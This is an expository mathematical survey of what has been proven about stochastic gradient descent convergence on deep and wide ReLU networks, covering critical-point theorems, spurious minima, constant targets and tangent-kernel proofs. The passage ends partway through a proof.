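# Convergence guarantees for stochastic gradient descent on deep ReLU networks: what is proven for wide and for deep architectures

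## What does it mean for training to converge?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for fitting a neural network to data. It starts from random weights, then repeatedly uses a small batch of examples to estimate how changing each weight would affect the error, and moves all the weights a short step in the direction that lowers the error. Much of the theory concerns networks built from the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the function $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)$, which has a kink at zero and is flat below it. In practice, SGD usually brings the error of a large ReLU network on its training examples close to zero. Classical optimisation theory does not explain this, because its guarantees are for convex functions, for which every local minimum is a global minimum, and the error of a ReLU network is almost never a convex function of the weights.

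Since about 2018, mathematicians have proved convergence guarantees for SGD on particular kinds of network, especially very wide ones. They have also proved that SGD fails on some networks that are much deeper than they are wide. These theorems seem to conflict partly because "convergence" can mean several different things.

### The network and its two risks

A fully connected network passes an input $x\in\mathbb{R}^d$ through $L$ hidden layers of $m$ neurons each. Put $h_0=x$ and

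$$h_\ell=\sigma(W_\ell h_{\ell-1}+b_\ell)\quad(\ell=1,\dots,L),\qquad f_\theta(x)=v^\top h_L+a,$$

where $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately. The entries of the matrices $W_\ell$ and of the vector $v$ are the weights, the $b_\ell$ and $a$ are the biases, and $\theta$ collects them all in one long list. The width is $m$ and the depth is $L$. The list has

$$P=m(d+1)+(L-1)\,m(m+1)+(m+1)$$

entries, so a modest network with $d=10$, $m=100$ and $L=3$ already has 21,401 parameters.

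Papers count layers differently. Some count the maps between layers, which gives $L+1$ for a network with $L$ hidden layers, so a "two-layer network" in this literature usually has one hidden layer. The networks also differ. *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Zou and Gu, 2019) omits the biases and trains only the hidden layers. *Overall error analysis for the training of deep neural networks* (Jentzen and Welti, 2020) keeps the biases and clips the output to a fixed interval.

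Suppose the $n$ training examples $(x_i,y_i)$ are independent draws from one distribution, and let $(X,Y)$ be a fresh draw. With squared loss, the empirical risk (or training loss) and the true risk are

$$\widehat R(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f_\theta(x_i)-y_i\big)^2,\qquad R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[(f_\theta(X)-Y)^2\big].$$

The target function $f^*(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x]$ is the best possible prediction of $Y$ from $x$. The true risk equals the mean squared distance between $f_\theta$ and $f^*$ plus the label noise, which no network can remove.

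### Gradient steps and the kink

Full-batch gradient descent repeats $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla\widehat R(\theta_t)$ with step size $\eta$. SGD replaces the full average by an average over a random minibatch $\mathcal{B}_t$ of $B$ examples:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{B}_t}\nabla_\theta\big(f_{\theta_t}(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 .$$

As the step size of gradient descent goes to zero, its path approaches a continuous curve called the gradient flow, which is easier to analyse but which a computer can only approximate. Theorems about SGD also differ in where the minibatch comes from. Zou and Gu draw it repeatedly from the same $n$ examples, so the steps follow the empirical risk on average. Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence proof for stochastic gradient descent*, draw fresh inputs at every step, so the steps follow the true risk on average.

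All of these formulas need a derivative of ReLU, which does not exist at zero. Any value between 0 and 1 is defensible, and TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX use 0. Hutzenthaler and colleagues obtain the same rule by replacing ReLU with smooth functions that are zero up to $1/(2r)$ and equal $z$ from $1/r$ onwards, taking the ordinary gradient, and letting $r$ go to infinity. Because a deep network applies one ReLU to the output of others, they smooth later layers more coarsely than earlier ones, which keeps the small errors from early layers inside the flat part of the later functions. The limit is the generalised gradient. *On the existence of global minima and convergence analyses for gradient descent* (2021) shows that it agrees with the ordinary gradient at almost every $\theta$.

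In exact arithmetic, SGD with a random start and a random step size follows the same path, with probability one, whatever value is chosen for ReLU's derivative at the kink. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) state this theorem in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* and report an exception in 32-bit arithmetic. They trained two copies of a network on the MNIST images of handwritten digits, with identical starting weights and minibatches, setting the derivative at the kink to 0 in one copy and 1 in the other. The copies agreed exactly until step 65 and then split, because rounding had set the input of one neuron to exactly zero. In 64-bit arithmetic they did not split. The convergence theorems assume exact arithmetic, so for them the kink is a technicality, and the flat half of ReLU causes far more difficulty.

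### Where training starts

Zou and Gu draw each hidden weight from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $2/m$, a scheme known as He initialisation. The factor of 2 compensates for ReLU setting negative inputs to zero. If $h$ is the output of one layer, each neuron in the next receives a Gaussian input with variance $2\|h\|^2/m$. ReLU halves the mean square of this input, so the expected squared norm of the next layer's output, summed over its $m$ neurons, is again $\|h\|^2$.

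Jentzen and Welti instead draw every parameter uniformly from $[-c,c]$, so $\theta$ starts at a random point in a $P$-dimensional cube whose sides do not shrink as the network widens. By the same calculation, without biases, each layer multiplies the squared size of the signal by about $mc^2/6$, which is about 67 for $c=2$ and $m=100$. The important difference between the two schemes is this scale, not the shape of the distribution, since PyTorch's default, as Bertoin and colleagues describe it, is uniform on $[-\sqrt{6/m},\sqrt{6/m}]$ and also has variance $2/m$.

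Each scheme suits a different kind of proof. In a very wide network with Gaussian weights of the right scale, training can succeed while the weights barely move. The tangent kernel, a matrix built from the network's gradients at the training inputs, also stays almost constant. The cube suits proofs that rely on restarts. Jentzen and Welti choose $c$ large enough for the cube to contain weights that approximate the target well, so a random start has some chance, however small, of landing near them. Both schemes give the weights random signs, and an unlucky draw can switch off a neuron or even a whole layer.

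### Three sources of error on new data

Let $\hat\theta$ be the weights that training returns, and let $\vartheta$ be any other weights in the cube, chosen for comparison. The noise cancels in a difference of true risks, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big|f_{\hat\theta}(X)-f^*(X)\big|^2=\mathbb{E}\big|f_\vartheta(X)-f^*(X)\big|^2+R(\hat\theta)-R(\vartheta),$$

where the expectation is over the fresh input only. Adding and subtracting the two empirical risks on the right, Jentzen and Welti bound the error by a sum of three terms:

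- approximation error: $\ \sup_x|f_\vartheta(x)-f^*(x)|^2$
- generalisation error: $\ 2\sup_{\theta\in[-c,c]^P}|\widehat R(\theta)-R(\theta)|$
- optimisation error: $\ |\widehat R(\hat\theta)-\widehat R(\vartheta)|$

The approximation error depends on the architecture and the target, and would remain even with unlimited data and perfect training. To bound it one needs some regularity in $f^*$, and the usual assumption is that the target is Lipschitz: for some constant $\Lambda$,

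$$|f^*(x)-f^*(x')|\le\Lambda\,\|x-x'\|_1\quad\text{for all inputs }x,x'.$$

A Lipschitz function is continuous, and there is a limit to how steep it can be. The square root on $[0,1]$ is continuous but not Lipschitz, because its slope grows without bound near zero.

The generalisation error is the largest gap between the two risks anywhere in the cube. The bound therefore holds wherever training ends up, but it can be loose. If a network is large enough to fit any labels on its training inputs, the cube may contain weights that fit the training set perfectly and do badly on other data. The generalisation term is then large, even if SGD never goes near those weights. Guarantees on new data for very wide networks therefore need an argument about which weights training finds.

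Most of the theorems about SGD concern the optimisation error alone.

### Four claims under one name

A paper that announces convergence may have proved any of these:

1. The gradient tends to zero: $\nabla\widehat R(\theta_t)\to0$.
2. The empirical risk tends to its infimum: $\widehat R(\theta_t)\to\inf_\theta\widehat R(\theta)$.
3. The weights reach a global minimiser: $\theta_t\to\theta^*$ with $\widehat R(\theta^*)=\inf_\theta\widehat R(\theta)$.
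4. The true risk tends to its optimum: $R(\theta_t)\to\mathbb{E}\big[(f^*(X)-Y)^2\big]$.

The weakest convergence result is that the gradient goes to zero, since this also happens at saddle points, at poor local minima and on plateaus. Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem of this type for deep networks without the ReLU in *Convergence of stochastic gradient descent for learning linear neural networks*. They show that under a regularised squared loss, the weights stay bounded and approach the set of points with zero gradient, with probability one. They know of no earlier result this strong for SGD, even for these simplified networks.

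Zou and Gu prove that, with probability at least $1-O(1/n)$ over the random start, gradient descent brings the training loss below any $\varepsilon>0$ in a number of steps that grows only like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. They assume that any two training inputs are at least a distance $\phi>0$ apart and that the width exceeds a threshold depending on $n$, $L$ and $\phi$. Their SGD theorem needs a different width and bounds the expected loss. The infimum of the training loss is zero here, so the network comes to interpolate the data, that is, to fit every example exactly.

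It is tempting to picture the weights settling at a best point at the same time, but there may be no such point. Kassing (2026), in *Deep ReLU Networks Can Fail the Best Approximation Property*, constructs a continuous target on a square for which a network with two hidden layers, of two neurons and one neuron, has no best weights. The key is the family

$$\sigma\big(1+\sigma(x_2)-t\,\sigma(x_1)\big),$$

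which turns into a jump along the line $x_1=0$ as $t$ grows. A network of finite weights cannot jump. Kassing shapes the target near the line so that a steeper ramp always does better: up to a rescaling of the square, the squared error exceeds that of the jump by $25/(8t)$ plus a term of order $1/t^2$. The error keeps falling towards its infimum and the weights run off to infinity. With one hidden layer this cannot happen for a continuous target on a convex domain. Kassing's error is a true risk, with inputs spread over the whole square. For finite data, his review of the literature reports that a network with one hidden layer and one output always has a minimiser, but that a counterexample exists with two outputs.

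Low training loss does not imply low true risk either, because a network can fit the noise in its labels. With noisy labels, even the best predictor $f^*$ has a positive training loss, so the converse also fails. Theorems on convergence to the optimal true risk assume that the number of examples $n$ grows or that each step uses fresh examples. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lets $n$ grow and proves that, for deep ReLU networks whose width is polynomial in $L$, $n$ and $d$, both gradient descent and SGD bring the true risk to its optimum at the minimax rate, which is the fastest rate any method can guarantee over the class of targets considered.

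### One network or a growing sequence

Zou and Gu prove that the training loss of a single fixed network goes to zero if the network is wide enough for its depth and the training data. Other theorems concern a sequence of ever larger networks, and their results depend on whether network size or training time is taken to infinity first.

In *Non-convergence of stochastic gradient descent in the training of deep neural networks*, Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek (2020) prove a positive and a negative convergence result in a single theorem. Both results concern a Lipschitz, non-constant target and a procedure that runs SGD from $N$ independent uniform random starts and keeps the weights with the lowest empirical risk. If the number of examples and $N$ go to infinity for each network before the networks grow, the expected error on new data tends to zero as width and depth increase. If $N$ stays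 fixed while the networks grow, the error does not tend to zero, however many examples and steps are used.

The two halves are compatible, since larger networks may need more starts. Proving the negative half takes only one sequence of networks on which the error stays high. In the sequence used in the proof, depth grows much faster than width, so an inactive layer eventually becomes almost certain. This does not show that SGD fails on any particular network of ordinary shape.

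### A single neuron with two examples

The smallest case already shows how much depends on the start. Take one ReLU neuron without a bias, $f_w(x)=\sigma(w^\top x)$, and two examples: $x_1=(1,0)$ with label 1, and $x_2=(0,1)$ with label 2. The empirical risk is

$$\widehat R(w)=\tfrac12\big[(\sigma(w_1)-1)^2+(\sigma(w_2)-2)^2\big].$$

Its gradient with respect to $w_j$ is $w_j-y_j$ if $w_j>0$, and zero otherwise. With step size $\tfrac12$, each positive coordinate halves its distance to its label at every step, and each negative coordinate does not change.

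| Start | Examples with a positive input to the neuron | End point | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ | both | $(1,2)$ | 0 |
| $(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$ | neither | $(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$ | 2.5 |
| $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ | the second | $(-\tfrac12,2)$ | 0.5 |

From $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, the loss starts at 1.25 and falls by a factor of four at each step, reaching about one millionth after ten steps. From $(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$, the neuron outputs zero on both examples and the gradient is exactly zero, so the parameters never change. The same happens with SGD, because the gradient on each example is also zero. Claim 1 in the list above therefore holds from the first step, even though the training loss stays at its initial value.

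The mixed start ends in a local minimum that fits one example and leaves the other inactive. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, show that for a single neuron, each example is either fitted exactly or inactive wherever the gradient vanishes. If the two inputs point in similar directions, fitting one raises $w^\top x$ for the other and may activate it. If they point away from each other, Lai and colleagues give conditions under which gradient descent stays stuck permanently. They also prove that gradient descent reaches a global minimum with high probability when the data have high enough dimension and all examples start slightly active.

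Adding a bias to a single neuron can make gradient descent more likely to fail. *Learning a Single Neuron with Bias Using Gradient Descent* (2021) considers inputs from a small ball around the origin, with every parameter, including the bias, initialized uniformly on $[-1,1]$. With probability close to one half, the initial bias is so negative that the neuron outputs zero on every input, and gradient descent never leaves its starting point. Without the bias, gradient descent with the same initialization and inputs converges to the global minimum with probability one.

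In the two-example problem, a random start with symmetric signs reaches zero loss one time in four. Ten restarts all fail with probability $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%. Extra neurons also help. The chance that a given example starts out inactive for all of $m$ independent neurons is $2^{-m}$, which is less than one in a thousand for $m=10$. To fit the example, an active neuron must also have an output weight of the right sign and stay active long enough.

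## What is proven for a network of any width and depth?

For a ReLU network of any width and depth, trained on any data, the general theorem about SGD guarantees only that the weights approach points where a suitably generalised gradient vanishes. It assumes that the weights stay bounded, which they may not. Any stronger guarantee needs a condition on the network or the data.

### Convergence to critical points

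Until 2018, convergence theorems for SGD covered convex losses, smooth losses and losses with convex kinks, such as the kink of $|w|$ at 0. They did not cover even a single ReLU neuron, because its loss can have a concave kink. For example, a neuron with weight $w$, no bias, input 1 and label 1 has loss $(1-\sigma(w))^2$, which is flat for $w\le0$ and starts to fall at $w=0$.

Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions*, closed this gap. They replace the gradient by the Clarke subdifferential $\partial\widehat R(\theta)$, which contains every limit of ordinary gradients at points approaching $\theta$, and all weighted averages of those limits. For the single neuron at $w=0$, the gradients tend to 0 from the left and to $-2$ from the right, so the subdifferential is the interval $[-2,0]$. A point is critical if its subdifferential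 contains zero. The theorem concerns the iteration

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t(g_t+\xi_t),\qquad g_t\in\partial\widehat R(\theta_t),$$

where $\xi_t$ is the minibatch noise, with mean zero given the past. It makes two main assumptions:

$$\sum_t\eta_t=\infty,\quad\sum_t\eta_t^2<\infty\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sup_t\|\theta_t\|<\infty\ \text{ with probability one.}$$

Under these conditions, with probability one, the training loss converges and every limit point of the weights is a critical point of the loss. The result holds for any width and depth, for convolutional and recurrent networks, and for the squared, hinge and logistic losses.

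The first condition puts no limit on how far the weights can travel, so training cannot stall just because the steps became too short. The second keeps the accumulated noise finite. Step sizes $c/t$ satisfy both conditions, but step sizes $c/\sqrt t$ and constant step sizes violate the second.

The word "tame" in the title refers to the geometry of the loss. On $n$ examples a ReLU network has at most $2^{nmL}$ activation patterns, and while the pattern stays the same, the squared loss is a polynomial in the weights. The weight space therefore splits into finitely many smooth pieces, some of them lower-dimensional boundaries between others. At a point on such a piece, the elements of $\partial\widehat R$ differ only in directions perpendicular to the piece. A curve that stays on the piece moves along it, so all of them predict the same rate of change of the loss. If the curve also follows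 $-\partial\widehat R$, its velocity has to be the shortest element available, and

$$\frac{d}{ds}\widehat R(\theta(s))=-\operatorname{dist}\big(0,\partial\widehat R(\theta(s))\big)^2 .$$

The loss strictly decreases along the curve except at critical points. As the step sizes shrink, SGD follows such curves more and more closely. If SGD kept returning to the neighbourhood of a non-critical point, the loss would drop by a fixed amount after each visit, which is impossible once the loss has converged.

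Some condition of this kind is necessary. Davis and colleagues mention a Lipschitz function of one variable whose subdifferential is the whole unit interval at every point, so every point counts as critical. Their theorem gives no convergence rate, whereas for smooth losses they quote a bound of order $t^{-1/4}$ on the expected size of the gradient.

Software applies the chain rule to one operation after another, with 0 as ReLU's derivative at the kink, so the result is not always an element of $\partial\widehat R$. For the function $\sigma(z)-\sigma(-z)$, which equals $z$, this yields a derivative of 0 at $z=0$, where the true value is 1. Bolte and Pauwels proved in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient method and deep learning* (2019) that the results of automatic differentiation still form a "conservative field". Along any reasonable curve, they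 give the correct rate of change of the loss at almost every moment, as the descent argument requires. False critical points like $z=0$ remain possible, but with a random start and step size, SGD lands exactly on one with probability zero.

### Weights that run off to infinity

The boundedness assumption is more serious. Suppose the labels are $\pm1$ and the loss on each example is the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-yf_\theta(x)})$, a common choice for classification. This loss is positive and continuous in the weights, so it has a positive minimum over any closed, bounded set of weights. If the training loss tends to zero, the norm of the weights must therefore tend to infinity, and the theorem of Davis and colleagues does not apply.

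The same can happen with squared loss, as in Kassing's example, where a steeper ramp always lowers the error. In a simpler case, the single input is uniform on $[-1,1]$ and the target jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Two ReLU neurons can produce the ramp $\sigma(tx+\tfrac12)-\sigma(tx-\tfrac12)$, whose true risk is $1/(24t)$.

Gallon, Jentzen and Lindner (2022) turned this kind of example into a theorem about training, in *Blow up phenomena for gradient descent optimization methods in the training of artificial neural networks*. For networks with one input, one hidden layer and at least two hidden neurons, they prove that there is a target for which every critical point has risk above some level that is strictly greater than the infimum. A gradient flow that starts below that level can never approach a critical point, because its risk cannot increase. If its weights stayed bounded, they would have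 a critical limit point, so they must diverge, even though the network fits the target better than it would at any critical point.

One can keep the weights bounded by confining them to a bounded set or by adding a penalty that grows fast enough with their size. Davis and colleagues extend their theorem to both cases, but the limit points are then critical points of the modified problem. For example, the weights may converge to a point on the boundary of the set where the original loss would still decrease if they could move outside it.

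### How bad a critical point can be

A critical point need not even be a local minimum. For the single neuron above, the subdifferential of the loss at $w=0$ contains zero, but the loss falls with slope $-2$ as $w$ increases from $0$.

Every ReLU network with at least one hidden layer also has local minima where the output is the same for every training example. One occurs when the biases of one hidden layer are so negative that all its neurons are off, with some margin, on all $n$ examples, and the output bias $a$ is set so that the output equals the average label. The training loss is then the variance of the labels. A small change in the weights leaves the layer off, so the output is still constant, and no constant has a lower loss than the average. This is a local minimum however wide and deep the network is, and it is a poor one whenever the network could fit the labels. Training ends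 up at such minima from a whole region of starting points, because only the constant can be adjusted once the layer is off.

Local minima with positive risk can also occur without inactive neurons. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2018) studied a sum of $m$ ReLU neurons without biases, with Gaussian inputs, so every neuron with non-zero weights is active on half of all inputs. A target network of the same size, with orthonormal weight vectors, produced the labels, so zero risk was attainable. They gave a computer-assisted proof that local minima with positive risk nevertheless exist for $m$ from 6 to 20. In their experiments, gradient descent often reached such minima, and more often as $m$ grew. Adding a few neurons beyond the number in the target network made them much rarer.

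A better algorithm probably could not avoid the bad points on all data, because fitting small networks is NP-hard in the worst case. Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2021), in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks*, proved this for minimising the squared training loss of a single ReLU neuron. For sums of two or more ReLUs, they proved it even when some choice of weights fits the data exactly. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method, including SGD with any polynomial number of restarts, can succeed on every data set.

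The hardness depends on the network being small. If the $n$ inputs are distinct, one hidden layer of $n$ neurons can interpolate the labels, and the weights are easy to construct by projecting the inputs onto a line that keeps them distinct and joining the labels with straight segments. Worst-case hardness therefore does not rule out convergence guarantees for wide networks.

### Constant targets

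SGD has been proven to succeed on ReLU networks of any width and depth for one kind of target, a constant function $f^*(x)=\xi$. Jentzen and Riekert (2021) proved this for one hidden layer in *A proof of convergence for stochastic gradient descent*, and Hutzenthaler and colleagues extended the proof to any number of hidden layers. The inputs may have any distribution on a bounded cube. If the step sizes are small enough but have an infinite sum, the true risk tends to zero with probability one.

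The proof also establishes that the weights stay bounded, instead of assuming it. It uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that training can only lower. In the notation used here, and up to an additive constant, it is

$$V(\theta)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big(\|W_\ell\|_F^2+\ell\,\|b_\ell\|^2\big)+\|v\|^2+(L+1)(a-\xi)^2 ,$$

where $\|W_\ell\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $W_\ell$. This is a weighted squared distance from $\theta$ to one obvious solution, in which the output bias is $\xi$ and every other parameter is zero.

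To see why $V$ decreases, multiply the weights and biases of layer $\ell$ by $1+s$, and all later biases too, including $a$. ReLU lets positive factors through, so the output of the network also grows by the factor $1+s$. In other words, the output changes at rate $f_\theta$ along this direction. Now add up these directions for all $L$ hidden layers and the output layer. Each weight appears once, $b_\ell$ appears $\ell$ times and $a$ appears $L+1$ times, which explains the coefficients in $V$. Centring the last term at $\xi$ subtracts $(L+1)\xi$ from the rate, so along $\tfrac12\nabla V$ the output changes at rate $(L+1)(f_\theta-\xi)$. For the squared loss this gives

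$$\langle\nabla V(\theta),\nabla R(\theta)\rangle=4(L+1)\,R(\theta)\ge0 .$$

Under gradient flow, $V$ therefore decreases at rate $4(L+1)R$. Since the risk $R$ never increases and $V$ is never negative, the risk after time $s$ is at most $V(\theta(0))/(4(L+1)s)$.

A discrete step adds an error proportional to $\eta_t^2$ times the squared gradient. Hutzenthaler and colleagues bound the squared gradient by the minibatch loss times a factor that depends on the size of the weights, which means a small enough step lowers $V$ whichever examples are in the minibatch. The noise disappears as the network approaches the target, so a constant step size is allowed here.

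For deep networks, "small enough" means extremely small steps. The largest permitted step shrinks roughly like $m^{-L}\|\theta_0\|^{-2L}$. For example, with $d=10$, $m=100$, $L=3$, inputs in $[-1,1]^{10}$, weights of variance $2/m$, zero biases and $\xi=1$, the condition requires steps of about $10^{-17}$. For one hidden layer, Jentzen and Riekert's condition depends on the width only through $\|\theta_0\|$.

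The theorem is consistent with the failures caused by inactive layers. If a layer is inactive, the network outputs a constant, but training can still move the output bias to the constant target $\xi$. The local minimum built above has a loss equal to the variance of the labels, which is zero when the target is constant.

For a non-constant target, put any constant $c$ in place of $\xi$ in $V$. The same calculation gives

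$$\langle\nabla V(\theta),\nabla R(\theta)\rangle=4(L+1)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f_\theta(X)-f^*(X))(f_\theta(X)-c)\big],$$

if the labels have no noise. Suppose the network has learned part of the target, so that $f_\theta=\alpha f^*+(1-\alpha)c$ with $0<\alpha<1$. The expectation is then $-\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[(f^*(X)-c)^2]$, which is negative, and $V$ increases. This is to be expected, since $V$ measures the distance to a constant network and training now has to move away from it.

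If $c$ is the mean of $f^*(X)$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the expectation is positive whenever the risk exceeds the variance of $f^*(X)$, that is, whenever the network does worse than the best constant. Hutzenthaler and colleagues expect this to yield bounds on the weights in that case, but it cannot show that a network ever does better than the best constant. They add that for many non-constant targets the conclusion itself is false, because SGD has a positive chance of ending in a local minimum that is not global.

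### Deep linear networks

Removing the ReLU leaves a product of matrices, $f_\theta(x)=W_{L+1}\cdots W_1x$. Such a network can represent only linear functions, but its loss is still non-convex in the weights. It has no kinks and no inactive neurons, and earlier work proved that gradient flow reaches global minima from almost every start, under conditions on the layer sizes. For SGD the theory is further behind. The almost-sure convergence to critical points that Nguegnang and colleagues proved in October 2026 holds for the penalised loss

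$$\widehat R(\theta)+\lambda\big(\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\big)^{\beta},\qquad \lambda>0,\quad\beta\ge L+1,$$

where $\lambda$ must also exceed a threshold set by the data if $\beta=L+1$. The value of this loss converges as well.

The hardest part is proving that the weights stay bounded. The loss of a linear network is a polynomial, so the theorem of Davis and colleagues implies that the weights approach critical points if they are bounded. But the usual proofs of boundedness assume that the gradient changes at a limited rate, and they don't apply here because the gradient of the squared loss can grow like $\|\theta\|^{2L+1}$. The gradient of the penalty grows at least as fast, like $\|\theta\|^{2\beta-1}$, and pulls large weights back. The step sizes have to shrink accordingly, or one step could overshoot and leave the weights larger than before.

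In one of the paper's experiments, with three weight matrices, $\beta=5$ and $\lambda=10^{-5}$, the formula gives a first step of about $3\times10^{-5}$. The weights stayed bounded even in runs with step sizes and penalties outside the theorem's conditions, so the conditions are probably stricter than necessary. Nguegnang and colleagues describe the case without a penalty as open. Even with the penalty, the limit may be a poor critical point. For example, when all the weights are zero, the gradient vanishes and the network outputs zero on every input.

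## Why does enough width bring the training loss to zero?

A wide enough ReLU network has no critical points with positive training loss near a typical random initialization, and gradient descent reaches zero loss without leaving that region. The proofs show this using the tangent kernel, a matrix whose smallest eigenvalue gives a lower bound on how fast the loss falls.

### The tangent kernel

The formulas are simplest for half the sum of the squared errors. Write $r_i=f_\theta(x_i)-y_i$ for the residual on example $i$, $r$ for the vector of all $n$ residuals, and

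$$\Phi(\theta)=\tfrac12\|r\|^2=\tfrac n2\widehat R(\theta).$$

A step of size $\eta$ on $\Phi$ is the same as a step of size $n\eta/2$ on $\widehat R$.

Let $J$ be the $n\times P$ matrix whose $i$-th row is the gradient of $f_\theta(x_i)$ with respect to the parameters. The tangent kernel is $K=JJ^\top$, with entries $K_{ij}=\langle\nabla f_\theta(x_i),\nabla f_\theta(x_j)\rangle$. The entry $K_{ij}$ tells how strongly a gradient step on example $j$ changes the prediction on example $i$. By the chain rule $\nabla\Phi=J^\top r$, so

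$$\|\nabla\Phi\|^2=r^\top JJ^\top r=r^\top Kr\ \ge\ \lambda_{\min}(K)\,\|r\|^2=2\lambda_{\min}(K)\,\Phi(\theta).$$

If $\lambda_{\min}(K)$ is positive, the gradient is zero only when the loss is zero. A positive $\lambda_{\min}(K)$ requires at least as many parameters as examples, because the rank of $K$ is at most $P$. If a layer is inactive, the network has the same gradient on every example, so all rows of $J$ are equal and $K$ has rank one. With more than one example, $\lambda_{\min}(K)$ is then zero. In the earlier example of a single neuron with two inputs, $K$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each example on which the neuron is active, so $\lambda_{\min}(K)=0$ at the mixed start.

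Under gradient flow, $\Phi$ decreases at rate $\|\nabla\Phi\|^2$. If $\lambda_{\min}(K)\ge\lambda>0$ for the whole of training, the inequality therefore gives

$$\Phi(\theta(s))\le e^{-2\lambda s}\,\Phi(\theta(0)).$$

The residuals follow $dr/ds=-Kr$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) diagonalises $K$ to show that, if $K$ did not change during training, the part of $r$ along each eigenvector would decay separately, at a rate equal to the corresponding eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalue therefore gives the slowest decay rate, and most of the error may decay much faster.

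For gradient descent with finite steps, $r_{t+1}=(I-\eta K_t)r_t$ up to terms of order $\eta^2$. A proof has to show that $\lambda_{\min}(K_t)$ stays bounded away from zero and that the finite-step error is smaller than the decrease in loss from the first-order term. Both are difficult for ReLU networks because $K$ contains the derivative of ReLU, which jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off.

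### A proof that needs one wide layer

Nguyen (2021), in *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent*, proves convergence despite the jumps in the ReLU's derivative. The theorem covers full-batch gradient descent on all the weights of a deep ReLU network with squared loss. It requires at least $n$ neurons in the last hidden layer, but the other layers can have any width. The proof omits biases, which don't affect the result.

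Let $H$ be the matrix whose $i$-th row contains the outputs of the last hidden layer on example $i$, also known as its features. The predictions are $Hv$, so the gradient of $f_\theta(x_i)$ with respect to the output weights $v$ is the $i$-th row of $H$. Splitting $K$ into the contributions of the different layers gives

$$K=HH^\top+\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}J_\ell J_\ell^\top,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda_{\min}(K)\ge\lambda_{\min}(HH^\top)=\sigma_{\min}(H)^2,$$

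where $J_\ell$ contains the gradients with respect to $W_\ell$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value. The sum over hidden layers contains derivatives of ReLU, but it is positive semidefinite, so the bound can ignore it. $H$ contains only ReLU itself, which is Lipschitz.

Let $\alpha=\sigma_{\min}(H_0)>0$ be the value at the start, and write $W_{L+1}=v^\top$. Allow each matrix to move by at most some chosen distance $\rho_\ell$, so its norm stays below $M_\ell=\|W_\ell(0)\|+\rho_\ell$. Put $M=M_1M_2\cdots M_{L+1}$ and $S=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}M_\ell^{-2}$, and let $\|X\|$ be the Frobenius norm of the matrix of inputs. The theorem assumes three conditions at the start:

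$$\alpha^2\ge\frac{16\|X\|M}{M_\ell\,\rho_\ell}\|r_0\|\ \text{ for all }\ell,\qquad \alpha^3\ge\frac{32\|X\|^2M^2S}{M_{L+1}}\|r_0\|,\qquad \alpha^2\ge16\|X\|^2M^2S.$$

For small enough $\eta$, the following statements then hold at every step $t$:

1. $\|W_\ell(t)\|\le M_\ell$ for every layer.
2. $\sigma_{\min}(H_t)\ge\alpha/2$.
3. $\Phi(\theta_t)\le(1-\eta\alpha^2/8)^t\,\Phi(\theta_0)$.

The proof is by induction. Suppose all three hold up to step $t$.

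*The weights stay bounded.* The gradient with respect to $W_\ell$ is at most $\|X\|(M/M_\ell)\|r\|$ in norm. By statement 3, the residuals up to now have shrunk at least as fast as a geometric series with ratio $q=\sqrt{1-\eta\alpha^2/8}$. The distance travelled by $W_\ell$ is therefore at most

$$\eta\,\|X\|\frac{M}{M_\ell}\|r_0\|\,(1+q+q^2+\cdots)\ \le\ \frac{16}{\alpha^2}\,\|X\|\frac{M}{M_\ell}\|r_0\|,$$

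because $\eta=8(1-q^2)/\alpha^2$ and $(1-q^2)/(1-q)=1+q\le2$. The bound does not depend on the number of steps, and the condition on $\alpha^2$ involving $\rho_\ell$ makes it at most $\rho_\ell$.

*The features stay independent.* Since ReLU is Lipschitz, small changes in the weights produce small changes in $H$, even when neurons switch on or off. Summing the effects of the weight changes in each layer gives $\|H_{t+1}-H_0\|\le16\|X\|^2M^2S\|r_0\|/(\alpha^2M_{L+1})$, and the condition on $\alpha^3$ makes this bound at most $\alpha/2$. By Weyl's inequality, each singular value changes by at most $\alpha/2$, so $\sigma_{\min}(H_{t+1})\ge\alpha/2$.

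*The loss shrinks.* Split the change in the predictions into a change of output weights with the old features, and a change of features with the new output weights:

$$r_{t+1}-r_t=H_t(v_{t+1}-v_t)+(H_{t+1}-H_t)v_{t+1}.$$

The change of output weights contributes exactly $-\eta H_tH_t^\top r_t$. Its inner product with $r_t$ is at most $-\eta\frac{\alpha^2}{4}\|r_t\|^2$, by statement 2. The change of features has norm at most $\eta Q\|r_t\|$ with $Q=\|X\|^2M^2S$, and the remaining condition says that $Q\le\alpha^2/16$. If $\eta$ is small enough, the square of the total change is at most $\eta Q\|r_t\|^2$ too. Expanding the square then gives

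$$\|r_{t+1}\|^2\le\Big(1-\frac{\eta\alpha^2}{2}+2\eta Q+\eta Q\Big)\|r_t\|^2\le\Big(1-\frac{5\eta\alpha^2}{16}\Big)\|r_t\|^2,$$

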